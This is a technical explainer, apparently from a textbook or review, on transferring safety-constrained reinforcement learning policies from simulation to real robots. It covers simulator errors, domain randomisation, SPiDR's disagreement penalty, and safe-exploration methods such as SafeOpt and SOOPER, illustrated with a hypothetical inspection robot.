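Walking depends on contact between feet and floor, which simulators simplify to save computing time. Real materials deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can switch between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues list the usual simplifications, such as treating contact as single points and soft material as springs. A simulator can therefore give the inspection robot the wrong braking distance even if its friction coefficient is right.

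Most simulators also assume that a motor produces the requested torque at once. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and their electronics cap the current. Torque also falls with battery voltage, which simulators rarely model, so the robot may brake less well at the end of a shift. The simulated inertia of the moving parts can be wrong too. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), one measured entry in a leg's inertia matrix was 76.5 per cent above the value in a simulator model that reproduced only the leg's kinematics.

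A policy can learn to exploit errors in its simulator. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) describes a penalty for braking a humanoid's knees with more than 150 W during deep crouches. Without the penalty, the policy could exploit the way the simulator clips torque, and the same motion could trip the real robot's overcurrent protection.

Delays add up across sensing, computation, communication and motors, and Gao and colleagues note that they can also vary from moment to moment. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports a delay of 17.5 ms between a command to a robot hand and the resulting joint reading. Including the delays in the simulator reduced the typical error between the simulated and real joints from 1.14° to 0.45°. For the inspection robot, the same 17.5 ms would be almost a whole decision interval.

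Sensor errors matter most for constraints on distance. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) notes that a simulator often supplies exact object positions, whereas a real system has to estimate them from camera images despite calibration errors, changing light and blocked views. If the inspection robot overestimates its distance from a person by 10 cm, it can come within 90 cm of them while its logged cost stays at zero. Simulated people also usually follow preset patterns, and if they always step aside, the policy can learn to rely on them doing so.

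The combined effect can be large. Robot-hand policies in *UniBYD* (2025) succeeded in more than 95 per cent of simulated attempts but in 62 per cent of real ones.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

The first remedy is to measure the robot and adjust the simulator until the two agree, which engineers call system identification. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), engineers fixed a legged robot's body in place with its legs in the air, sent it a series of joint targets and recorded the motion. They then replayed the targets in 4,096 parallel simulations, each with different physical parameters $p$, and searched for the parameters that minimised

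$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\| q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p) \big\|^2$$

where $q_i$ contains the joint angles at moment $i$. They fitted each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus one delay for the whole robot. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, that makes 49 numbers.

This method assumes that the simulator's equations have the right form. If they leave out play in the gears, the search may compensate with too much friction, which fits the recorded motion but not other motions. Engineers can detect this by replaying recordings that they held out of the fit. The team also has to measure foot friction separately, because the feet don't touch the floor in recordings made in the air.

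Fitting a detailed motor model has usually required test stands and torque sensors. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes a way to do it using only the joint-angle sensors the robot already has.

When no simple equation describes a motor well, engineers can train a neural network on recorded commands and the resulting motion, then run it inside the simulator. The network can replace the motor model or correct it. Aljalbout and colleagues describe networks that adjust the simulator's predicted state and others that alter the action before the simulator applies it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) applies learned actuator models to robots with pressure-driven muscles, which respond with a lag and whose friction depends on the load.

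A learned motor model is reliable only if the recordings it was trained on cover the motions the policy will use. Over a million training episodes, a policy has many chances to find a command for which the model predicts more torque than the motor can deliver. A policy that often issues commands outside the recorded range may be exploiting such errors, and the team can then record those commands on the robot and retrain the model.

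### Domain randomisation

Some error remains after any fit, and some conditions differ from one site to the next. Domain randomisation therefore trains the policy across many simulators. If $\xi$ stands for the randomly drawn physical parameters, the constrained version of the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \le d$$

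where $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the policy's expected reward and cost in simulator $\xi$. Engineers usually centre the ranges on measured values. The robot-hand researchers varied each joint's friction by up to 10 per cent either way. The humanoid engineers used narrow ranges in the first two phases of training and widened them in the third.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that the method relies on real-world conditions falling within the training range. Engineers could widen the inspection robot's friction range to include wet tiles, but a policy that cannot tell the floors apart would then have to walk the same way on all of them. To keep a metre from people on the wettest floor, it would have to walk at 0.43 m/s everywhere.

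### Inferring the floor from recent motion

A policy can avoid that compromise if it can infer its current conditions. In teacher-student training, engineers train a teacher policy that receives the simulator's true parameters, including friction. They then train a student policy to reproduce the teacher's behaviour using only the information the real robot's sensors provide.

Rapid motor adaptation, which *RMA* (2021) introduced for legged robots, trains a separate network to estimate the hidden parameters:

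1. In simulation, an encoder compresses the true parameters $e_t$ into a short vector $z_t = \mu(e_t)$. The policy trains with this vector as an extra input.
2. An adaptation module learns to estimate the vector from the robot's recent states and actions, by minimising $\|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2$.
3. On the real robot, where $e_t$ is unknown, the policy uses the estimate $\hat z_t$.

*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses a history of 70 steps, or about two seconds. The researchers let the policy walk with estimates from an untrained module, trained the module on the results, and repeated the process until it converged, so the module learned from the stumbles its own errors caused.

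The method assumes that the hidden parameters affect the robot's recent motion and lie within the training range. On a floor more slippery than any in training, the module may return the vector for a more familiar floor. It also cannot detect a floor the robot has not reached. The inspection robot covers 3 metres in two seconds at full speed. On wet tiles it needs 3.9 metres to stop short of an approaching person, so it may have to slow down before its feet can detect the water. If falls and close passes cluster just after the robot moves onto a different surface, the estimate probably arrives too late.

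A student policy can also be less safe than its teacher. The humanoid student had no sensor for its position in the room and drifted sideways, so the engineers increased the permitted position error for its pelvis from 0.5 m to 0.8 m. A constraint that the teacher met using exact information needs to be checked again with the student.

### What an average over simulators hides

Suppose we expect the inspection robot to take 0 unsafe steps per episode in 90 per cent of the simulators and 0.5 in the other 10 per cent, which have wet floors. The average is 0.05, within a budget of 0.1. But the robot works in one plant, and if that plant has wet floors, we should expect 0.5 unsafe steps in every episode. Over an eight-hour shift this comes to 1,440 unsafe steps, when the budget allows 288.

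The policy can also be unsafe if the real robot differs slightly from every simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the action with the higher reward is also more likely to lead to an unsafe state. With one choice of numbers, the higher-reward action has a 55 per cent chance of leading there in the simulators and 60 per cent in reality, while the alternative has a 50 per cent chance in the simulators and 55 per cent in reality. If the budget corresponds to a 55 per cent chance, training selects the higher-reward action, which meets the limit in every simulator but breaks it on the real system. The same failure can occur however small the mismatch is.

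### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost. The proof compares the two one step at a time. Let $C_k$ be the policy's expected discounted cost if the first $k$ steps follow the simulator's physics and all later steps follow the real robot's. Then $C_0$ is the real cost $C_{\text{real}}$, and as $k$ grows, $C_k$ approaches the simulated cost $C_{\text{sim}}$. Two neighbouring values differ only in the physics of a single step:

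$$C_k - C_{k+1} = \gamma^{k+1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s'_{\text{real}}) - V(s'_{\text{sim}})\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected future cost on the real robot from state $s$, and the two next states $s'$ follow from the same state and action. Two quantities limit this difference. The mismatch $W$ is the distance between the real and simulated next states (for random outcomes, the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to shift one set of outcomes to turn it into the other). The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that $V$ can change per unit of distance between states. Each difference is therefore at most $\gamma^{k+1} L W$. Adding them all up gives

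$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar W$$

where $\bar W$ is the average mismatch over the states and actions that occur in simulation, with later ones counting for less. With many simulators, both terms on the right become averages over them.

With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $L$ = 1 and a mismatch of 0.01, the second term is 0.99 × 1 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99. If the budget is 1, the simulated cost has to be 0.01 or less to guarantee that the real cost stays within it.

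A Lipschitz constant of 1 is optimistic when the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. If the inspection robot walks straight past a person at a distance of 1.02 m, it incurs no cost. If its path shifts 5 cm closer, it spends 16 steps inside the one-metre zone, for a discounted cost of up to 15. The discounted cost can therefore change by 300 per metre. With $L$ = 300, a mismatch of 1 cm adds about 300 to the bound, three times the highest possible discounted cost. A cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches a person would give a more useful bound.

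Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a version of the bound that needs no Lipschitz constant. It measures the mismatch by total variation, a difference in probabilities. If the next-state probabilities differ by 1 per cent at every step, the bound adds 99 out of a possible 100.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

The bound suggests training the policy with a higher cost wherever the simulator may be wrong:

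$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma L \max_\xi W_\xi(s,a)$$

where $W_\xi$ is the mismatch between simulator $\xi$ and the real robot. In the numerical example, the penalty is 0.0099 per step. Because the discounted weights of all steps add up to 100, the total is 0.99, the same as in the bound. The main text of the paper by As and colleagues prints an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the per-step penalty, which would make the total 99. The proof in their appendix needs only the smaller penalty. The larger one is still safe, but it would rule out many acceptable policies.

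Nobody can calculate this penalty before deployment, because the mismatch depends on the real robot. SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization, replaces it with the disagreement among $n$ simulators that start from the same state and action:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j}), \qquad \tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. The weight $\lambda$ is a setting that engineers choose, unlike the Lagrange multiplier of the same name. Training has four steps:

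1. Draw a batch of random simulators to run the policy in, and draw $n$ more for each of them to measure disagreement.
2. At each decision, let the policy choose an action and let the main simulator compute what happens next.
3. Compute the next state in each of the $n$ other simulators too, and add $\lambda v$ to the cost.
4. Pass the recorded episodes to any CMDP method, such as a Lagrangian one.

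For example, suppose four simulators have friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the inspection robot brakes as hard as each floor allows. In one decision, it loses 0.04 m/s on the most slippery floor and 0.16 m/s on the least slippery. The variance is about 0.0019, so with $\lambda$ = 500 the penalty is almost 1, about the same as the penalty for a step too close to a person. If the robot brakes gently enough for the most slippery floor, all four simulators predict the same speed and the penalty is zero. Training therefore favours braking early and gently. The team may have to rescale the state so that one fast joint doesn't dominate the sum, which mixes distances, angles and speeds.

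The guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the real mismatch. As and colleagues prove that a multiple of $v$ achieves this with high probability, apart from some error terms. One of these terms allows for a difference between the real robot and the whole set of simulators, which the proof assumes is small and the algorithm cannot measure. For example, if every simulator assumes a full battery, they all predict the same outcome for a hard turn that the robot cannot make on a low battery, so the penalty does not discourage the turn.

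### Trials on a race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested the method on two real machines, using policies trained only in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. A Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow walking commands while keeping every joint out of the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs could strike each other. They ran each car policy five times and each quadruped policy ten times.

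On both machines, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both. SPiDR's policies also performed better on the car, because they drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. On the quadruped, moving to hardware reduced task performance by a similar amount with both methods. In a repeat of the quadruped experiment with PPO instead of SAC, again only SPiDR kept within the constraint on the real robot.

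They also tested two simpler remedies on the race-car task. Training with a stricter budget lowered the real car's cost but did not bring it within the limit, even with a training budget of zero, which the solver failed to meet in simulation. When they instead widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the resulting policies still broke the constraint in simulated tests.

Adding simulators to the ensemble made little difference beyond a certain point. On three simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained with eight or more simulators stayed within the constraint budget. Training took only slightly longer with up to 32 simulators.

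These results are encouraging, but they come from few trials. A policy that completes ten independent runs without a fall could still have a true fall rate as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The quadruped walked forwards on command at no more than 0.45 m/s, less than a third of the inspection robot's speed, and its constraint protected its joints rather than people.

Choosing $\lambda$ also required real trials. As and colleagues recommend starting on the robot with a high value, which gives a cautious policy, and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe if the initial value is high enough, but nobody can be sure beforehand that it is. Later policies also depend on measurements from the robot as well as on simulation.

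A separate simulated test shows that SPiDR can sometimes cope with an effect missing from every training simulator. The researchers trained race-car policies on a model without the forces between tyres and ground, then tested them on one that included these forces. Only SPiDR kept within the constraint. A likely reason is that the simulators' predictions differed most for fast manoeuvres, where tyre forces matter most. The empty battery would be harder to cope with if it affected motions for which the simulators' predictions were similar.

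Tangri and Calliess retested SPiDR on three simulated tasks with 20 training runs each. It stayed safe but earned less reward than their own method, and they had to tune its penalty for each environment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) adds that As and colleagues used very limited randomisation in a navigation task, and that the penalty can make policies too conservative when the randomisation ranges are wide. Both criticisms come from researchers with a competing method, but the original SPiDR paper also shows the need for tuning.

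### Training for the worst case

Robust training requires the policy to meet its budget in every simulator within a chosen set $\mathcal{P}$. The resulting problem is a robust CMDP:

$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi) \le d$$

In the earlier example, where the expected cost is 0.5 in a tenth of the simulators, the worst-case cost is 0.5 and the policy fails. A policy that passes will also meet its budget on the real robot if the robot behaves like one of the simulators in the set. If every simulator omits some real effect, the policy can still violate the constraint, as it can with SPiDR.

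Robust CMDPs are hard to solve because the worst simulator for reward may differ from the worst one for cost. For example, the first may have a heavy load and the second a wet floor. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train the policy against an adversary that chooses the dynamics. Lagrangian methods can also fail to find a policy that meets the constraint, even if one exists, because they rely on strong duality, a theoretical property that no longer holds. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) therefore drops the Lagrange multiplier.

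The policies can also be very cautious. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. If the inspection robot has to keep to its wet-tile speed throughout the plant, a 15-metre walk takes 35 seconds instead of 10.

A compromise is to give more weight to the bad simulators without planning only for the worst. In the example, the worst fifth of the simulators have an average cost of 0.25, which still exceeds the budget of 0.1. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses this kind of weighting in a method called RAMU, though it applies the weighting to the possible outcomes of each step. In the simulated tests of *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), RAMU was safe in 80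 per cent of test environments, compared with 87 per cent for a worst-case method, but earned slightly more reward.

On the real quadruped, RAMU followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials (standard error 4.8 percentage points), and the robot fell in the rest. SPiDR's policies completed every trial. But RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator, without domain randomisation. As and colleagues think this is the main reason it failed, and suggest combining RAMU with domain randomisation. This comparison therefore does not show that a disagreement penalty is better than a risk-averse or worst-case method trained on the same variety of simulators.

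### First trials on the robot

The inspection robot's team should fit the simulator first, then randomise what it cannot measure or control. The team can add SPiDR's penalty without replacing its CMDP solver, so the penalty is worth trying before a full worst-case method. Whichever method the team uses, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the real robot, so the team has to measure the cost again on hardware.

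For the first trials, the team can use a padded dummy on a moving base instead of a person, and record distances with external cameras. Replaying the robot's logged commands in the simulator helps explain any excess cost. If the simulated and real joints move differently, the motor model or the delay is probably wrong. If the joints agree but the robot's path differs, the floor contact is a more likely cause. If the path also agrees and only the robot's own distance readings are wrong, the fault is in the sensing.

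If a robot already has a safe but slower controller, Tangri and Calliess's method can test a new policy before the robot runs it. The method reweights the old controller's recorded episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions, then uses the result to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's cost. The new policy has to resemble the old one, and the test may need a lot of data. In two of their three tasks, they allowed 10 million steps, which the inspection robot would take 56 hours to collect.

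## Learning on the real robot: safe exploration

Some faults in a policy appear only on the real robot. If the inspection robot's rubber feet grip in a way that no simulator reproduced, the policy can adapt only by using data from those feet on the real floor. Reinforcement learning gets such data by trying actions that the current policy would not normally choose, and some of those actions are unsafe. For example, a robot that has never braked hard on wet tiles has no data on what happens when it does, and it may fall when it tries.

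Safe exploration means learning by trying new behaviour while satisfying the constraint throughout. This requirement is stricter than in simulation, where only the finished policy has to be safe.

### Why the robot needs prior knowledge

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the robot behaves. Without such an assumption, a thousand safe stops at 0.4 m/s don't rule out a fall at 0.41 m/s. Safe exploration therefore requires a safe way to begin and a reason to believe that results from tried actions carry over to untried ones.

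Exploration usually starts from a cautious controller, which doesn't have to perform well and which engineers can often get from a simulator or from experience with similar machines. To judge whether untried behaviour is also safe, they can use a model of the robot or a limit on how quickly safety can change. Suppose the inspection robot brakes in front of a padded barrier and must leave a gap of at least 0.5 m. At 0.4 m/s, it leaves at least 0.9 m. If the engineers know that each extra 1 m/s reduces the gap by at most 2 m, every speed up to 0.6 m/s is safe. The robot can then try 0.6 m/s, measure the gap, and extend the range again if the gap is more than 0.5 m.

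*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that this procedure works. Let $g(s)$ be the safety of state $s$, $h$ the lowest acceptable value and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of $g$. If $l(s')$ is a lower bound on the safety of a known state $s'$, the robot may add a new state $s$ to its safe set when

$$l(s') - L\,\|s - s'\| \ge h$$

Each new state is proved safe from an earlier safe state, starting from a set that the engineers already know to be safe. The proof holds if all the measured bounds are correct, which has probability at least $1-\delta$. It also depends on $L$. If the robot's feet start to skid and the stopping margin shrinks by 5 m for each extra 1 m/s, the robot could hit the barrier at 0.6 m/s.

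A state can also be safe in itself but have no safe way out. The inspection robot might walk down a wet ramp without trouble and then be unable to climb back. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, describes exploration methods that check for a return path before the robot enters a new state.

### Tuning a few settings with SafeOpt

SafeOpt applies this reasoning to a controller with a few adjustable settings, such as how hard the robot brakes. It models the results of trials with a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every untried setting. The standard deviation is small near settings the robot has tried and larger further away. A function called the kernel expresses how smoothly the engineers expect results to vary with the settings.

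Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt to tune a controller. Their version accepts a setting $a$ only if its pessimistic estimate clears the safety threshold:

$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min}$$

Suppose the predicted stopping margin is 0.8 m, the multiplier $\beta$ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5 m. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the pessimistic estimate is 0.6 m and the robot may try the setting. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the estimate is 0.4 m and SafeOpt rejects the setting, even though its predicted margin is the same.

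The algorithm shortlists the accepted settings that might be the best and those whose results might allow it to accept more. It then tries the one whose performance is most uncertain, because that trial is likely to be the most informative. In a one-dimensional illustration, the algorithm found a local optimum after 5 trials and the global one after 13. On a real quadrotor, it improved a poor starting controller without a failure.

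The multiplier of 2 came from these experiments. If the Gaussian process is correct, there is a 2.3 per cent chance that the true value at a setting that only just passes is below the threshold. In thirty independent trials of such settings, the chance of at least one failure is about even. A guarantee for the whole sequence needs a larger multiplier.

The 2015 version also treated good performance as a sign of safety. A controller that reacts strongly to small errors can follow its target closely but still overshoot and demand more of the motors than the limits allow. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) therefore estimated performance and each safety constraint separately, and required every constraint estimate to meet its limit. They also used results at one flying speed to help choose safe settings at another.

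SafeOpt can find only the best setting reachable through a chain of safe trials. Suppose the inspection robot is stable when it walks slowly and when it trots, but stumbles at speeds in between. Starting from a slow walk, SafeOpt would never find the trot. Any method that extends a safe set step by step has the same limitation.

It also works for only a few settings. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, and a policy network can have over 100,000 weights to set. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that this approach typically ignores how one action affects the states that follow, since it treats each trial as a single measurement.

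### Learning a model inside a stable region

A robot can get more from its data by learning a model of how each action changes its state. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) combines such a model with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step, the robot is returning to its resting state. The states from which it returns form the region of attraction.

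As a simplified example, suppose the number is the tilt of the inspection robot's body. At a tilt of 10°, the model predicts 8° at the next step, give or take 1°. The worst case is 9°, so the tilt falls. At 20°, the model predicts 17°, give or take 4°. The worst case is 21°, so the robot cannot count this state as safe. If data from smaller tilts reduce the uncertainty to 2°, the worst case becomes 19° and the safe region can grow to include 20°, provided that the worst case is also a decrease at every smaller tilt.

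The algorithm starts from a policy with a small region of attraction and tries only actions that keep the robot inside it. It then updates the model and looks for a policy with a larger region. The paper proves that the estimated region always lies within the true one if the model is correctly calibrated. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) presented an earlier version of the idea, which learned the region for a fixed controller and needed an approximate model and a matching Lyapunov function to begin.

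These requirements are hard to meet on a walking robot. The 2017 method checks states on a grid, so a robot with 36 state variables and ten grid values for each would have $10^{36}$ states to check. The method also relies on someone resetting the system at every time step, as Wendl and colleagues note, and nobody can return a falling robot to a chosen posture 50 times a second.

### Recovery policies and safety critics

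Methods that scale to larger robots usually replace the proof with learned components. A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely the robot is to fail within the next $H$ decisions if it takes a proposed action. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and may, for example, lower the body and widen the stance.

The horizon $H$ must be long enough for the robot to stop. On wet tiles, the inspection robot needs about 1.5 seconds, or 76 decisions, to stop from full speed, so a critic that predicts only 25 decisions ahead would warn too late. A longer horizon gives an earlier warning but makes prediction harder and may trigger more unnecessary takeovers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) examines this trade-off on a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped. Its critics predicted imminent failures.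 Their predictions also differed more from each other in conditions outside their training range, and these larger differences give the robot another reason to be cautious.

A critic can learn to recognise failure only from examples of failure, which engineers want to avoid on hardware. They can train it in simulation instead, but then it inherits the simulator's errors. Wendl and colleagues note that such scalable methods differ in how well they maintain safety during learning.

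Takeovers can also distort what the policy learns. Suppose the policy leans the robot so far that it starts to fall, and the recovery policy steadies the robot and walks it to the gauge. The episode has a good return, so an update that ignores the takeover makes the lean more likely. *SafeExplorer* (2026) corrects the gradient for this bias. The correction does not depend on the type of robot, but the complete method needs a pretrained recovery policy, a measure of distance from normal posture and a suitable size for the safe region.

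The most relevant hardware results come from *SLowRL* (2026), which fine-tuned simulator-trained jumping and trotting policies on a real Go2. A recovery policy protected the robot during learning. Low-rank adaptation limited how much the trained policy could change by freezing its weights and learning a small correction to each layer. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the simplest (rank-1) correction has 512 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. A rank-1 correction was enough for the policy to perform as well on the real robot as it had in simulation. Fine-tuning took 46.5 per cent less time than with ordinary PPO and caused almost no safety violations. These gaits are much closer to the inspection robot's task than a quadrotor's settings are, but the method was tested on only two skills, with no proof that it would be equally safe for another.

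Another approach, Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most in simulation. According to *Who Improves the Robot?*, it kept average costs under control in robot experiments and reduced forgetting of earlier skills.

Switching abruptly to a safe controller can destabilise a robot. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) blends the learner's action with the safe controller's and adjusts the mixture gradually. On a real cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole, the safe controller's share fell over time as the learner improved. A cart-pole is far simpler than a quadruped, but the mixture is useful to log on any robot.

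### ActSafe and the cost of pure exploration

Like some earlier methods, ActSafe (2025) offers provable safety, but it does not need a grid of states. It learns a model and an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and considers only policies that stay within the budget under pessimistic predictions. It first ignores the task reward and chooses whichever of these policies is expected to improve the model most, then stops exploring and maximises reward.

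It guarantees safety throughout and near-optimal performance at the end, but the robot may perform arbitrarily badly while exploring. For example, the inspection robot might spend its first 50 episodes learning a great deal about how it turns on an empty floor, without taking any gauge readings. The theory also requires a search for the worst plausible model, which is generally intractable. According to Vignola and colleagues, practical versions approximate this search with heuristics and so lose the original guarantee.

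### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, lets the robot pursue its task while it explores. It starts with a fallback policy $\hat\pi$ that meets the budget but may perform poorly. The fallback can come from recorded data or from a simulator, for instance through SPiDR's training method.

The robot also learns a model of its own dynamics. In practice this is an ensemble of neural networks, and the spread of their predictions, $\sigma_n(s,a)$, measures how uncertain the model is after $n$ episodes. SOOPER uses the model to calculate what it would cost to take action $a$ now and then hand over to the fallback:

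$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big]$$

The second term works like SPiDR's penalty and makes the estimate pessimistic. With a large enough weight $\lambda$, the estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst model that fits the data, so SOOPER doesn't need to search for that model.

At each decision $t$, the robot adds this estimate to the discounted cost it has already accumulated in the episode, $c_{<t}$. It may take the learner's action only if

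$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Suppose the budget $d$ is 1 and the robot's cost rises gradually as it approaches a person. The robot has accumulated a cost of 0.6 so far. If the discounted estimate for the next action is 0.3, the total is 0.9 and the robot takes the action. If the estimate is 0.5, the total is 1.1 and the fallback takes over until the episode ends.

The rule lets the robot explore places that the fallback would never visit, as long as it can still hand over to the fallback afterwards within the budget. In the proof, if an action passes the test, the expected cost of handing over at the next decision is within the budget. The robot then either takes another action that passes or hands over.

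### Planning up to the fallback

The learner trains in episodes simulated with the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. An episode ends when the fallback would take over on the real robot. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from there.

Suppose the inspection robot can squeeze past a worker, but doing so triggers the fallback, which earns 40 points by moving slowly to the gauge. A wider path avoids the takeover and earns 70 points. The higher reward favours the wider path, even without a separate penalty for triggering the fallback. If the fallback would earn more than any safe alternative, the learner can still choose to trigger it.

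This arrangement turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so engineers can train the learner with standard algorithms and no Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in tests on a cart-pole and a simulated race car, the learner continued to incur high costs because it received no signal that it was triggering the fallback. With early endings, it triggered the fallback less and less often.

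The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without it, the robot might settle for the best policy that already looks safe and never gather the data needed to show that a better one is safe too. The size of the bonus has to suit the task. On the cart-pole, the learner missed better policies when the bonus was too small and wasted episodes on exploration when it was too large.

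### SOOPER's two theorems

The first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. It assumes that

- random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution,
- dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants,
- the dynamics are regular enough for a chosen kernel to describe, and the model's uncertainty range always contains the truth,
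- the fallback meets the budget under every model that was plausible at the start.

The probability $1-\delta$ refers to whether the model's range is correct, not whether a given episode stays within budget. If the range is correct, the average cost is within budget, but an unlucky slip can still take one episode over it. The discount weakens the guarantee further, because violations late in an episode add little to the discounted cost.

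The smoothness assumption excludes a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when someone comes within a metre of the robot. The costs in Wendl and colleagues' race-car and Safety Gym experiments also jump like this, so the theorem does not strictly apply to those experiments.

The proof also requires a very large uncertainty weight:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

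where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost per step, $n_s$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the multiplier on the model's uncertainty and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C$ = 1, $\gamma$ = 0.99, 36 state variables, $\beta$ = 2 and $\sigma_w$ = 0.1, the weight is about 14,000. A model uncertainty of just 0.0001 would then add 1.4 to the cost of a single step, and a budget of 1 would trigger the fallback at once. A practical system needs a smaller weight, chosen by experiment. In the cart-pole tests, higher weights kept the robot consistently within its constraint and lower ones brought more reward.

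The second theorem concerns performance. Regret is the reward that the robot misses by not yet having the best safe policy, and cumulative regret adds this up over $N$ episodes:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J^* - J_n\big) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$$

Here $J^*$ is the best safe policy's expected return, and $J_n$ is the robot's expected return in episode $n$. $\Gamma$ measures how much the model could still learn from the data. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per episode would halve. But $\Gamma$ grows with the data, and the bound shows average regret falling only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$.

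The proof divides the regret into reward lost through unnecessary takeovers and reward lost by planning with an imperfect model. Both shrink as the model improves. ActSafe's theory covers only the final policy, so this guarantee on reward earned during learning is an advance. However, the theorems assume kernel-based models, whereas the experiments use neural networks whose uncertainty ranges nobody has proved correct.

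### SOOPER's tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in one simulator and continued learning in another with different physics. The five tasks included a walking humanoid, a Safety Gym navigation task and a race car. SOOPER was the only method that met the constraint throughout learning in all five. In each task, it earned about as much reward as any other method that stayed safe, or more. The comparison included SAILR, an earlier safe-exploration method that also ends episodes at a takeover, and two CMDP solvers that do not guarantee safety during learning.

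SOOPER also stayed within the constraint on a cart-pole task with camera images as input, and when random noise changed each action by up to an eighth of its full range. In another test, the researchers replaced the learned fallback with a simple program that braked the robot. Learning remained safe but became slower, because the program gave the learner no information about how to reach the goal.

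The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car whose policy chose an action 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In the first set of runs, the fallback came from a simulator, and the car then learned on the real track. Over five random seeds, the average reward roughly doubled and the average cost stayed within the constraint throughout. A second set of five runs, with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, also improved while meeting the constraint.

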